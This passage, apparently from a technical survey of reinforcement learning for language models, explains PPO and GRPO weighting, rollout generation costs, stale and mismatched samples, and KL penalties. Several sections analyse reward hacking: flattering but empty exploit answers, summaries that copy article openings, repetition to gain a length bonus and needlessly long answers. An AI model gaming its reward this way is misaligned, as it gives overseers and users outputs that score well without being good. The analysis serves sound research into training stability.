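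PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token by only its own ratio. This generally biases the gradient, because the ratio does not correct for how often the policy reaches the token's context. Suppose the old policy tried induction in 50% of its proofs and the current one tries it in 5%. Half of the old batch is still induction proofs, and the later tokens in them can all have ratios near 1. Much of the update then comes from proofs the current policy rarely writes.

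Even so, per-token weights did better than whole-response weights or no weights in Bai and colleagues' maths experiments. The bias stays small as long as the batch comes from a policy close to the current one, which is why PPO needs fresh rollouts.

### Where the time goes

A language model generates its tokens one at a time, and for each one the GPU must read the model's weights from memory. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A GPU that reads 3.2 terabytes per second needs 20 milliseconds for one pass over the weights, so a response grows by at most 50 tokens per second and takes over five minutes to reach 16,000 tokens. Splitting the model across several GPUs shortens each pass, but the response still needs 16,000 passes in sequence.

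Training on a finished response is faster than generating one because all of its tokens are known, so the model can process them in parallel and use one pass over the weights for thousands of tokens. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang et al., 2026) explains that memory bandwidth therefore limits generation, while arithmetic limits training.

Generating many responses at once uses the hardware more efficiently because they share each pass over the weights. In *TAILROLL*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured that a response in a batch of 256 grew half as fast as one generated alone, so total output per second was 128 times higher. This advantage shrinks as responses finish and the batch empties.

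In *synchronous* training, the update starts only when every response in the batch is complete. Suppose four GPUs each generate a share of the batch at 50 tokens per second per response, and the longest response on each has the following length:

| GPU | Longest response | Finishes after | Then idle for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 tokens | 120 s | 280 s |
| B | 8,000 tokens | 160 s | 240 s |
| C | 10,000 tokens | 200 s | 200 s |
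| D | 20,000 tokens | 400 s | 0 s |

The GPUs are idle for 720 of 1,600 GPU-seconds, or 45% of the time. Adding more GPUs to share the responses would not make generation finish sooner, because the 20,000-token response would still take 400 seconds. GPU D is also inefficient towards the end, when it may be generating only one response.

Real batches contain a few responses that are much longer than the rest. On a set of maths problems, Jacob and colleagues found that 1% of responses exceeded 20,000 tokens and the longest had 28,000. When the task was writing database queries, 99% of responses stayed below about 1,400 tokens but the longest reached 15,000. Idle GPUs and half-empty batches together wasted 17% to 40% of all GPU-hours. In an extreme case from *BatchGen* (2026), the last eight or fewer of 256 responses, each longer than 40,000 tokens, accounted for 30% to 80% of generation time.

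Better scheduling cannot remove this delay. Gholipour and colleagues tested a scheduler that was given every response's length in advance, and its total time was within 0.2% of the ordinary scheduler's. In nearly every set-up, the typical step took at most about 1% longer than its longest response.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SortedRL*, report that generation can take 70% of training time when responses may reach 16,000 tokens, and that a single rollout step for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. Other measurements from 2026, including those in *ROSE* (2026), a paper on training agents, fall in a similar range:

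| Source | Model and task | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | 14 billion parameters, mostly short responses | 50% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | 32 billion parameters, same task | 55% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | 14 billion parameters, contest maths, limit of 8,000 tokens | 66% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | 14 billion parameters, mixed tasks | 76% |
| *ROSE* | Agent tasks | Over 70% |
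| *BatchGen* | Longest responses above 40,000 tokens | 60–80% |

The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which generation took over 90% of the time for long outputs.

Generation took a larger share of the time on mixed tasks than in contest maths, even though the median response had only 366 tokens, compared with 5,434. *CTRL* (2026) describes a likely reason. The amount of training work depends on the total number of tokens, but training cannot begin until the last responses are finished. A batch with many short responses and a few very long ones is therefore quick to train on but slow to generate.

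### Four models in memory

Classic PPO for language models also needs a lot of memory, because it uses four models: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. In a common set-up, a model in training takes 16 bytes per parameter, which covers its weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A frozen model takes only 2. If all four models have 32 billion parameters, the memory adds up as follows:

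| Model | Trained or frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Trained | 512 GB |
| Critic | Trained | 512 GB |
| Reward model | Frozen | 64 GB |
| Reference model | Frozen | 64 GB |
| Total | | 1,152 GB |

This would fill more than fourteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, not counting memory for the text being generated. A smaller critic or reward model reduces the total.

GRPO removes only the critic, which reduces the total to 640 gigabytes. Developers can also remove the reward model if a program computes the reward, and the reference model if they drop the KL penalty, but neither change is part of GRPO.

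In exchange, GRPO needs several responses to every prompt. Gholipour and colleagues point out in their survey that if all of them earn the same reward, every advantage in the group is zero and the time used to generate them is wasted. PPO can work with a single response per prompt. Zhang and colleagues used one per prompt in their maths experiments, with 512 prompts in each batch.

### Faster generation from the current policy

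Some remedies speed up generation while still drawing every rollout from the current policy. Jacob and colleagues observe that on-policy training can compute gradients for finished responses while others are still being generated, as long as it updates the weights only after the last response is done. Their system moves the remaining responses onto fewer GPUs and uses the freed ones to begin training. It ran up to 1.36 times as fast as the ordinary setup. The training data stay the same, so the added difficulty is mostly in engineering.

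*Speculative decoding* speeds up the generation of each response. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the policy checks them in parallel and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that preserves the policy's own probabilities. The draft model becomes less accurate as the policy changes, so Shanghai AI Laboratory keeps training it alongside the policy for its scientific model, Intern-S2-Preview. According to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), this made generation about twice as fast and training as a whole 1.7 times as fast. These figures imply that generation had taken about 82% of training time. Speculative decoding does not shorten the time that agents spend waiting for tools.

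Another option, used by Gholipour and colleagues, is to end a response early once enough others in its GRPO group have finished, and leave the unfinished text out of the update. Combined with moving responses between processors, this cut step time by 21% to 22% in training on long reasoning chains. Rewards over 300 steps were about as high as without it. But the method systematically removes the longest responses from training, which could matter if a hard problem needs a long solution.

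Length-aware scheduling has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues start more prompts than the GPUs can handle at once, update the policy as soon as enough responses have finished, and generate the remaining responses with the updated policy. They add no new prompts until the whole current group is finished, so long responses are delayed but not discarded. In their tests, idle time fell from 74% to less than 6%, and a model training on logic puzzles reached the same score with 41% fewer samples.

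The drawback is that each batch contains responses of similar length, and the batches of short, usually easier responses come first. Zhang and colleagues think this order helps learning, but it also changes the averages from which some algorithms compute advantages. The strictly on-policy version discards the text of interrupted responses.

### Accepting older rollouts

The original PPO method reduces the need for new rollouts by training on each batch several times. Suppose generating a batch takes 70 minutes and one training pass takes 30. Four passes over one batch then take 190 minutes, while single passes over four fresh batches take 400. From the second pass on, however, the policy is no longer the one that generated the rollouts, and each pass reuses the same small set of successes and failures.

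*Partial rollouts* keep the longest responses from delaying training. When enough responses have finished, the system used for *Intern-S2-Preview* pauses the others, updates the policy on the finished ones, and then continues the paused responses with the new weights. This preserves the text already generated, but a single response may now contain passages from several versions of the policy. The system therefore records which version generated each token and with what probability. It discards a response if its oldest part comes from more than three updates ago.

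*Asynchronous* training goes further by having one group of GPUs generate responses continuously while another trains on the finished ones and regularly sends the first group new weights. This has become common for training tool-using agents, whose rollouts can take a long time. *GLM-5* (2026) cites the severe idle time of synchronous training on long agent tasks as the reason for using it, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also reports large-scale asynchronous training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports over 80 million rollouts across twelve training jobs, with capacity for up to 1,920 GPUs in training and 8,576 in generation.

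The *staleness* of a token is the number of updates between the policy that wrote it and the policy now training on it. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, divide it into the staleness that builds up while a response is being generated and the staleness added while it waits to be used. For example, a response might contain equal numbers of tokens from versions 10, 11 and 12 of the policy, then wait until training reaches version 15. Its tokens were on average one update old when the response was complete, and waiting added three, so its average staleness is four.

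Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths while varying the maximum staleness of the training data. Older data slowed early learning, most of all at the highest limit of eight updates. Much of this delay is avoidable, because when generation runs faster than training, finished responses accumulate and age without speeding anything up.

Li and colleagues discard some of this surplus based on each response's age and how much the policy's probabilities for its earlier text have changed. If those probabilities have hardly changed, the age of a long response counts for less. This is meant to keep hard problems, which take longest to solve and many of which would be lost if the oldest responses were always discarded. The method matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

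A firm limit on staleness sometimes forces generation or training to pause. Discarding everything above the limit would also waste long responses that are only partly out of date. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes a compromise in which a response enters training if a large enough fraction of its tokens is fresh, but its stale beginning is left out of the update.

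The Upstage developers also found that asynchronous training is biased toward short responses at the start. Short responses finish first, so they would make up nearly all of the earliest batches. The developers therefore generate several batches' worth of responses before the first update and fill each batch with a mix of lengths.

Asynchronous training does not have to wait for generation, but the generating GPUs still sit idle some of the time because their workloads are uneven. Gholipour and colleagues measured idle time of 17% in a synchronous run, 22% when samples could be up to one update stale, and 27% when they could be up to two updates stale.

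### When two programs disagree about the same model

Even a rollout with a staleness of zero may not be exactly on-policy. The program that generates text, such as vLLM, and the one that computes gradients, such as Megatron, add numbers in different orders, so rounding makes their probabilities differ slightly even with the same weights. In *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, a tiny difference can send a token to a different sub-network and change the probabilities much more.

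*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether this mismatch matters. It compared training Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on samples from vLLM and on samples from a slower generation program built to match the training program exactly. Each batch was used for only one update, so the samples were never stale. With vLLM, accuracy on contest maths problems from AIME 2024 rose to 0.293 and then fell to 0.067, while with the matching program it reached 0.534. The mismatch alone caused the collapse, although it was small for the average token. In a related run with a smaller model, the largest gaps in log-probability were around 1, meaning one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

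The same paper found that the usual warning sign, the estimated KL divergence between the current and old policies, can fail. In one GRPO run, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps while these estimates stayed almost flat. The run computed both policies' probabilities with the training program, so the estimates did not reflect how vLLM had actually sampled the text.

The gap between the current policy and the program that wrote the text therefore has two parts, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, separate as follows:

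$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{change in the policy}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{mismatch between programs}}$$

The labels "train" and "gen" show which program computed the probability. PPO's ratio clipping was designed for the first part. For the second, developers also multiply each token's gradient by the mismatch ratio, $k_t = \pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}} / \pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}$. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the generation program gave it 0.03, this ratio is 10.

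Using the exact ratio lets a few such tokens dominate the update. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated from measurements on a trained mixture-of-experts model that using the exact ratio made the bound on the gradient's error more than twenty times as large as it was without correction.

Developers limit the weights in two main ways. *Truncated importance sampling* caps the ratio, so a token with an extreme ratio still contributes to the update, only less than its exact weight would require. *Masking* drops such tokens altogether. A masking method called IcePop keeps the exact ratio inside a fixed band and sets the weight to zero outside it. With a cap of 2 and a band from 0.5 to 5, the results are:

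| Mismatch ratio | Weight with truncation | Weight with IcePop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |

Truncation makes sense if a token with an extreme ratio is still useful for training. Masking is safer if the ratio is mostly an artefact, for example because the token went through different sub-networks in the two programs. A mask drops the token regardless of its gradient's direction, whereas PPO's ratio clipping keeps any gradient that would bring the ratio back towards 1.

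Recent models use both approaches. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* measures each token's ratio against the probability recorded during generation, which combines staleness and mismatch in one number, and excludes tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range. *GLM-5* also uses the recorded probabilities with a two-sided limit, so it doesn't need to store old versions of the policy.

*Intern-S2-Preview* truncates its weights, so that every token it keeps contributes to the update. Its training program also reuses the generation program's choice of sub-networks, which removes much of the mismatch at its source, and it masks only the tokens on which the two programs still differ strongly. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for physics olympiads, masks whole responses. Its test uses the product of all token ratios, so even small mismatches can compound into an extreme value in a long response.

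A fixed cap on the mismatch ratio acts mainly on tokens the model is unsure about, much as ratio clipping restricts rare tokens most. For example, if a token's odds are three times as high in the training program as in the generation program, the ratio is 2.8 when the training program gives the token a probability of 0.1, but only 1.02 when the probability is 0.99. Yu and colleagues use a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident. Their method had the highest average accuracy on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested. They also found that raising very small weights reduced accuracy, which suggests that only large weights need a limit.

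None of these corrections fully solves the problem. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that truncation and masking sometimes only delayed a collapse. The comparison with the exact program was more encouraging, because training with one combination of existing corrections closely tracked the run without mismatch.

### More work for the limit on each update

Limiting how far the new policy moves from the old one matters more when the data are staler. Clipping has almost no effect when each fresh batch is used for only one step, but when the data are eight updates old, many probability ratios are already far from 1 before the first step. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, a run that sent new weights to the generating GPUs after every update held a benchmark score of about 0.30. An otherwise identical run that sent them after every eight updates peaked near 0.34 and fell to about 0.14 by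 step 449.

Clipping ignores unsampled tokens and also treats tokens with a large mismatch like any others. Yang and colleagues narrow the clipping range for the tenth of tokens in each batch whose ratios are furthest from 1. With this change and the reuse of sub-network choices, the model scored 35.8% on AIME 2024 with a lag of one update and 34.8% with a lag of eight.

Bai and colleagues replace clipping with a KL penalty against a recent snapshot of the policy. They refresh this snapshot regularly and keep it separate from the policies that generated the data. Their method achieved higher average accuracy than GRPO in all seven comparisons with reused or stale rollouts, by up to 2.58 percentage points. Like clipping, this penalty does not limit how far the model drifts from its starting point.

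## How a KL penalty ties the model to a reference model

Limits tied to the old policy start afresh with every batch, so a limit on total drift has to refer to something that stays put. In the classic recipe this is the reference model, and training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

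Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The coefficient β is the amount the objective subtracts from the average reward for each nat of divergence. At β = 0.1, an extra nat of divergence increases the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

### A charge at every token

Nobody can compute this divergence exactly, because it sums over every possible response. Training code estimates it from the sampled tokens instead. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, give the reward for token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens as

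$$R_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t=T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The old policy appears here because it generated the tokens. With β = 0.1, if it gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gave it 0.10, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 3, or 0.11. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.10, the penalty is −0.07, which raises the reward. The policy cannot gain from negative penalties on average, because the expected penalty at each position is β times a KL divergence, which is never negative.

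In standard training from human feedback, the reward model scores only the complete response, so the KL penalty is the only part of the reward that applies at every token. PPO's critic learns to predict future penalties along with the final score. A token can therefore get a low advantage because it leads to text to which the reference model assigns low probability, even if the token's own penalty was small. Unlike a learned dense reward, the penalty is calculated directly from the two models' probabilities, so it has no prediction errors for the policy to exploit.

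### What the penalty does to an exploit

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple formula. For a single prompt, writing out the average and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into a probability distribution:

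$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Lambert calls this policy the "reward-tilted reference".

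Suppose the reference model produces some exploit, such as a flattering but empty answer, with a probability of 0.001. The reward model scores it 2 points above all honest answers. At the optimum, the odds of the exploit are its odds under the reference model times $e^{2/\beta}$:

| β | Exploit's share of responses at the optimum | Divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.01 nats |
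| 0.5 | 5% | 0.16 nats |
| 0.2 | 96% | 6.4 nats |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 6.9 nats |

A policy that always produces the exploit diverges from the reference by ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. At β = 1, the penalty for this is 6.9 points and the gain is only 2, so the optimal policy rarely uses the exploit. At β = 0.2, the penalty falls to 1.4 points, and the optimal policy usually uses the exploit. The penalty therefore discourages exploits but does not forbid them. It rules out only responses that have zero probability under the reference model, and language models normally give every token some probability.

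The KL penalty suppresses an exploit less if the reference model already produces it more often. With a reference probability of 0.01, the exploit's share at β = 0.5 would be 36% instead of 5%. The penalty also applies to better answers. If an answer started at 0.001 and deserved its 2 extra points, a β large enough to suppress the exploit would suppress that answer too.

A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's text. They also estimated the optimum by sampling many responses from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training samples, PPO still earned clearly less than this optimum,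 though more training closed most of the gap. Stopping training early can therefore keep an exploit less common in the model's responses than it would be at the optimum.

Their summarization experiments show how strongly training can amplify a behavior of the reference model, even with a KL penalty (β = 0.1). The reference model copied the first three words of a news article into its summary 10.4% of the time, and the trained model did so 77.6% of the time. If all copied summaries had received one score and all others another, the formula implies that a difference of about 0.34 points in favor of copying would explain the whole increase.

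Labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons, so the reward model may have predicted their preferences correctly. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers looked mainly for copying because it is quick to check.

### Origins, and how developers set β

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI brought the penalty to training large pretrained language models from human preferences. In 2019 they trained GPT-2 models with up to 774 million parameters to write summaries and to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They credit earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used similar penalties with rewards based on music theory and on people's reactions in conversations.

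The penalty kept the policy's outputs varied and within the range where the reward model was valid. In the style tasks, it also helped define the task, since labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Stiennon et al.'s 2020 summarization paper and the 2022 InstructGPT paper kept the penalty but used a different reference, a model already fine-tuned on human-written examples. The InstructGPT paper also reported that reinforcement learning lowered scores on public language benchmarks, and that mixing pretraining text into the training reduced this loss more than raising β did.

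In 2019, runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

The error $e$ is the gap between the measured divergence and the target, as a fraction of the target. The controller clips it to the range −0.2 to 0.2.

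If the target KL is 6 nats and the measured KL is 6.6, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 9 nats the error is 0.5, but the controller caps it at 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the most it can in one step. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 steps. The adaptive penalty in the 2017 PPO paper, which measured divergence from the old policy, could double its coefficient after one update.

The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text, in continuations of 24 tokens. Producing the exploit above every time takes 6.9 nats, so the 10-nat target would allow it every time and the 6-nat target about 91% of the time. A target limits the total divergence, but the policy can still diverge in whatever way raises the score most.

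PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* still implements this method, but Lambert reports that most developers have gone back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty. He describes a recipe for command-line agents, TMax, in which a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward. The final version of TMax sets β to zero.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

The plain log-probability difference is a noisy estimate of the KL divergence. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that it can even come out negative, which a true divergence never does. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discussed alternatives that developers now call k1, k2 and k3. With δ for the log-probability of the sampled token under the policy minus that under the reference model, they are

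$$k_1 = \delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\delta} - 1 + \delta$$

If a position has two possible tokens, and the reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.5 each while the policy assigns 0.6 and 0.4, the true KL divergence is 0.0201 nats.

| Estimator | If the first token is sampled | If the second token is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.0201 |
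| k2 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.0199 |
| k3 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.0201 |

All three averages are close to the true value, but a single k1 estimate can be off by a factor of ten. The k3 estimator is attractive for monitoring a run because it is correct on average, never negative and, when the two models are close, much less noisy than k1.

Training, however, needs the gradient of the divergence, and a good estimate of the value can give a bad gradient. For any estimator $k$, the correct gradient of its average has two parts:

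$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta k + k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

The gradient of the KL penalty has two parts. The first comes from the change in the estimate for a given token, and the second comes from the change in how often the policy samples that token. Developers usually compute only one of them. PPO for human feedback puts the penalty in the reward, which the optimizer treats as a fixed number, so only the second part remains. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, which the optimizer differentiates, but only the first part remains because automatic differentiation does not differentiate through the sampling step.

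In the two-token example, the correct gradient with respect to the first token's logit is 0.097. A positive value means the penalty lowers the token's probability back towards the reference.

| Estimator | Penalty in the reward | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.097 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.002 | 0.097 |
| k3 | −0.003 | 0.100 |

With k1 in the loss, the penalty's average gradient is exactly zero, so the penalty adds noise but doesn't pull the model towards the reference model. With k3 in the reward, the small remaining gradient points away from the reference model. *EMA Policy Gradient (2026)* shows that k3 in the loss, GRPO's usual choice, gives the gradient of the KL divergence with the reference model as the first argument instead of the second.

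Near the reference model the two directions hardly differ, but for a rare exploit they differ a lot. If the policy uses the exploit with reference probability 0.001 in half of its responses, the divergence is 2.8 nats with the policy first and only 0.7 with the reference first. The reference-first version mainly charges the policy for neglecting what the reference model does, and a policy that still answers honestly half the time has not neglected much. If the exploit depends on one token and the rewards are unscaled, the point at which reward and penalty balance shifts as follows:

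| β | Exploit's share with the intended gradient | Exploit's share with k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 90% |

So a large β that would keep the exploit rare in the classic formulation may not do so in GRPO's.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the k1 and k3 estimators of KL, each in the reward and in the loss, in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with checkable answers, using fresh samples and four values of β from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable, including three of the four with Llama.

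The other two combinations trained stably, and k1 in the reward gave better final models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on maths and 19% higher on college science questions, while Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. A program checked the answers, so these results do not show which version better resists a flawed reward model.

When the KL penalty is in the reward, penalties on later tokens also count against the earlier tokens that led to them. When it is in the loss, each token is penalized only for the divergence at its own position, so even k2, which gives the right gradient for a single token, misses part of the gradient for a whole response.

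Reusing rollouts adds another error, because the old policy generated the tokens but the penalty applies to the current one. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's penalty omits the probability ratio needed to correct for this, and proposes multiplying each token's k3 by that ratio. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid that has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2. That gradient also becomes biased on older samples, though generally less than the gradients of k1 and k3.

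Even an imperfect penalty can help with stale data. Shah and colleagues found that highly asynchronous training became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

### Why the charge can discourage long reasoning

The classic formulation sums the KL penalty over all the tokens in a response, while the reward for a correct answer does not grow with length. Suppose the policy diverges from the reference model by 0.01 nats per token and β is 0.05. The average penalty is then 0.25 for a 500-token solution, 1 for a 2,000-token solution, and 5 for a 10,000-token solution. If a correct answer earns 1 point, solutions longer than 2,000 tokens lose more to the penalty on average than they can gain by being correct. The policy can reduce the penalty by writing less or by staying closer to the reference model.

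Ye and colleagues identify this as a possible obstacle to learning long chains of reasoning, and they compensate with a small bonus for longer responses. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems and rewarded only correct answers, it did not learn to search for solutions. With the bonus, its responses became longer, and it began to check its work and go back when it found a mistake.

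The comparison changed the bonus but not β, so it does not show that the penalty was the obstacle. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to write longer solutions without any bonus in maths, but not in programming. The bonus was also open to reward hacking, since models often collected it by repeating themselves.

GRPO's original formula largely avoids the problem by dividing each response's total loss, including the penalty, by the number of tokens. A solution ten times as long then gets the same average penalty if it diverges equally at each token. Lambert notes that many reasoning recipes omit the penalty.

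### How the penalty and clipping act together

In PPO, the KL penalty is part of the reward, so it affects the advantages. Clipping acts later in the same iteration, during the gradient steps.

Suppose again that β = 1 and that the exploit starts with a probability of 0.001 and scores 2 points above honest answers. At first the policy equals the reference model, so the penalty is zero and the exploit has a large positive advantage. Each time its probability grows by a factor of 1.2, the penalty rises by ln 1.2, or 0.18 points. If clipping held the growth to that factor in every iteration, the exploit would reach its final probability of 0.7% after about 11 iterations. The penalty then cancels the extra score, so the advantage falls to zero and the growth stops.

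If the clipping band let the exploit grow by a factor of only 1.1 per iteration, it would take about 21 iterations to level off at the same share. In this idealized case, the KL penalty determines the exploit's final share, while clipping affects how quickly it gets there.

When the KL penalty is part of the reward, clipping can remove a token's whole gradient, including the penalty's contribution. GRPO adds its penalty outside the clipped term, so the penalty still acts on tokens whose reward gradient clipping has removed.

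### Putting both limits into one objective

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two limits increasingly conflict. A policy that has to stay near both the old policy and the reference model has less and less room as those two move apart, and good policies may lie outside the overlap. The argument treats the KL penalty as a fixed boundary, although a policy can cross any distance if the reward is high enough. Their alternative replaces both limits with a weighted pair of penalties:

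$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[A(x,y)\big] - \beta\Big(\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + (1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\Big)$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. He and colleagues prove that this pair of penalties equals a single penalty toward a blend of the two models, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{old}}^{1-\alpha}$. As the old policy improves, the blend moves toward better responses. This helps only if the reward is sound, because if the old policy has begun to exploit the reward model, the blend moves toward the exploit too.

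The experiment compared standard PPO with two versions that use the paired penalty, one without ratio clipping (Dual-PPO) and one with it (Dual-PPO-Clip). The task was to give helpful answers in dialogue. A larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged 1,000 test responses.

| | PPO | Dual-PPO | Dual-PPO-Clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 9.07 | 9.52 | 9.58 |
| Wins against the starting model | 80.9% | 88.4% | 90.4% |
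| Wins against PPO | – | 58.5% | 60.4% |
| Coefficient on divergence from the reference model | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |

The new versions won, but the lower half of the table shows that they differed from PPO in more than the objective. Their pull towards the reference model, α times β, was three to five times weaker than PPO's, and they used a higher learning rate and fewer passes over each batch. Any of these could explain part of the gain. The judge was also the model that supplied the training rewards, so a policy that had learned to exploit its preferences would have looked better in this test.

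The paper's main method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), pursues the same objective without PPO. It trains the policy to imitate its own sampled responses, giving more weight to those with high advantages and to those to which the reference model assigns a higher probability than the old policy does. With GPT-4-Turbo as a separate judge, DAR won an average of 92.4% of comparisons with the starting model across three tasks, against 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. Its lead was smaller with a reward model trained on human preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DAR won 54.2% of comparisons with the starting model, against 52.3% for RLOO, a critic-free method similar to GRPO.

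He et al. also report that DAR earns more reward for a given amount of divergence. However, they measured DAR's divergence with the blended penalty, which with α = 0.1 mostly measures distance from the recent old policy. They measured the baselines' divergence from the starting model, so the curves are not directly comparable.

The weight α has a large effect on total drift. If every update reached its optimum, repeated updates would settle at

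$$\pi_\infty(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\alpha\beta)}$$

This is the optimum of the ordinary penalty with coefficient αβ. With β = 1, the share of the exploit that scores 2 extra points would settle at 5% for α = 0.5 and at 96% for α = 0.2. At α = 0, only the penalty toward the old policy remains, so the policy never settles. The exploit's share would pass 99% after six updates.

He and colleagues' experiments with DAR fit this pattern. Lowering α at a fixed β improved performance and made responses longer. At α = 0, the model began to hack its reward with needlessly long answers, and 8% of its responses never reached an end marker.

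## How dense rewards work and how models exploit them

A 10,000-token solution may succeed because of one good substitution and contain hundreds of sentences that made no difference. A single reward at the end does not identify the substitution. GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage, so if a model reaches the right answer after a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too. Working out which tokens contributed to the reward is called *credit assignment*. PPO uses its critic for this, while dense rewards score the steps of a solution as well as its answer.

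### How PPO spreads a final reward over earlier tokens

PPO computes advantages with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015. At each token it takes the reward plus the change in the critic's prediction V, and then adds up these differences over the rest of the response:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

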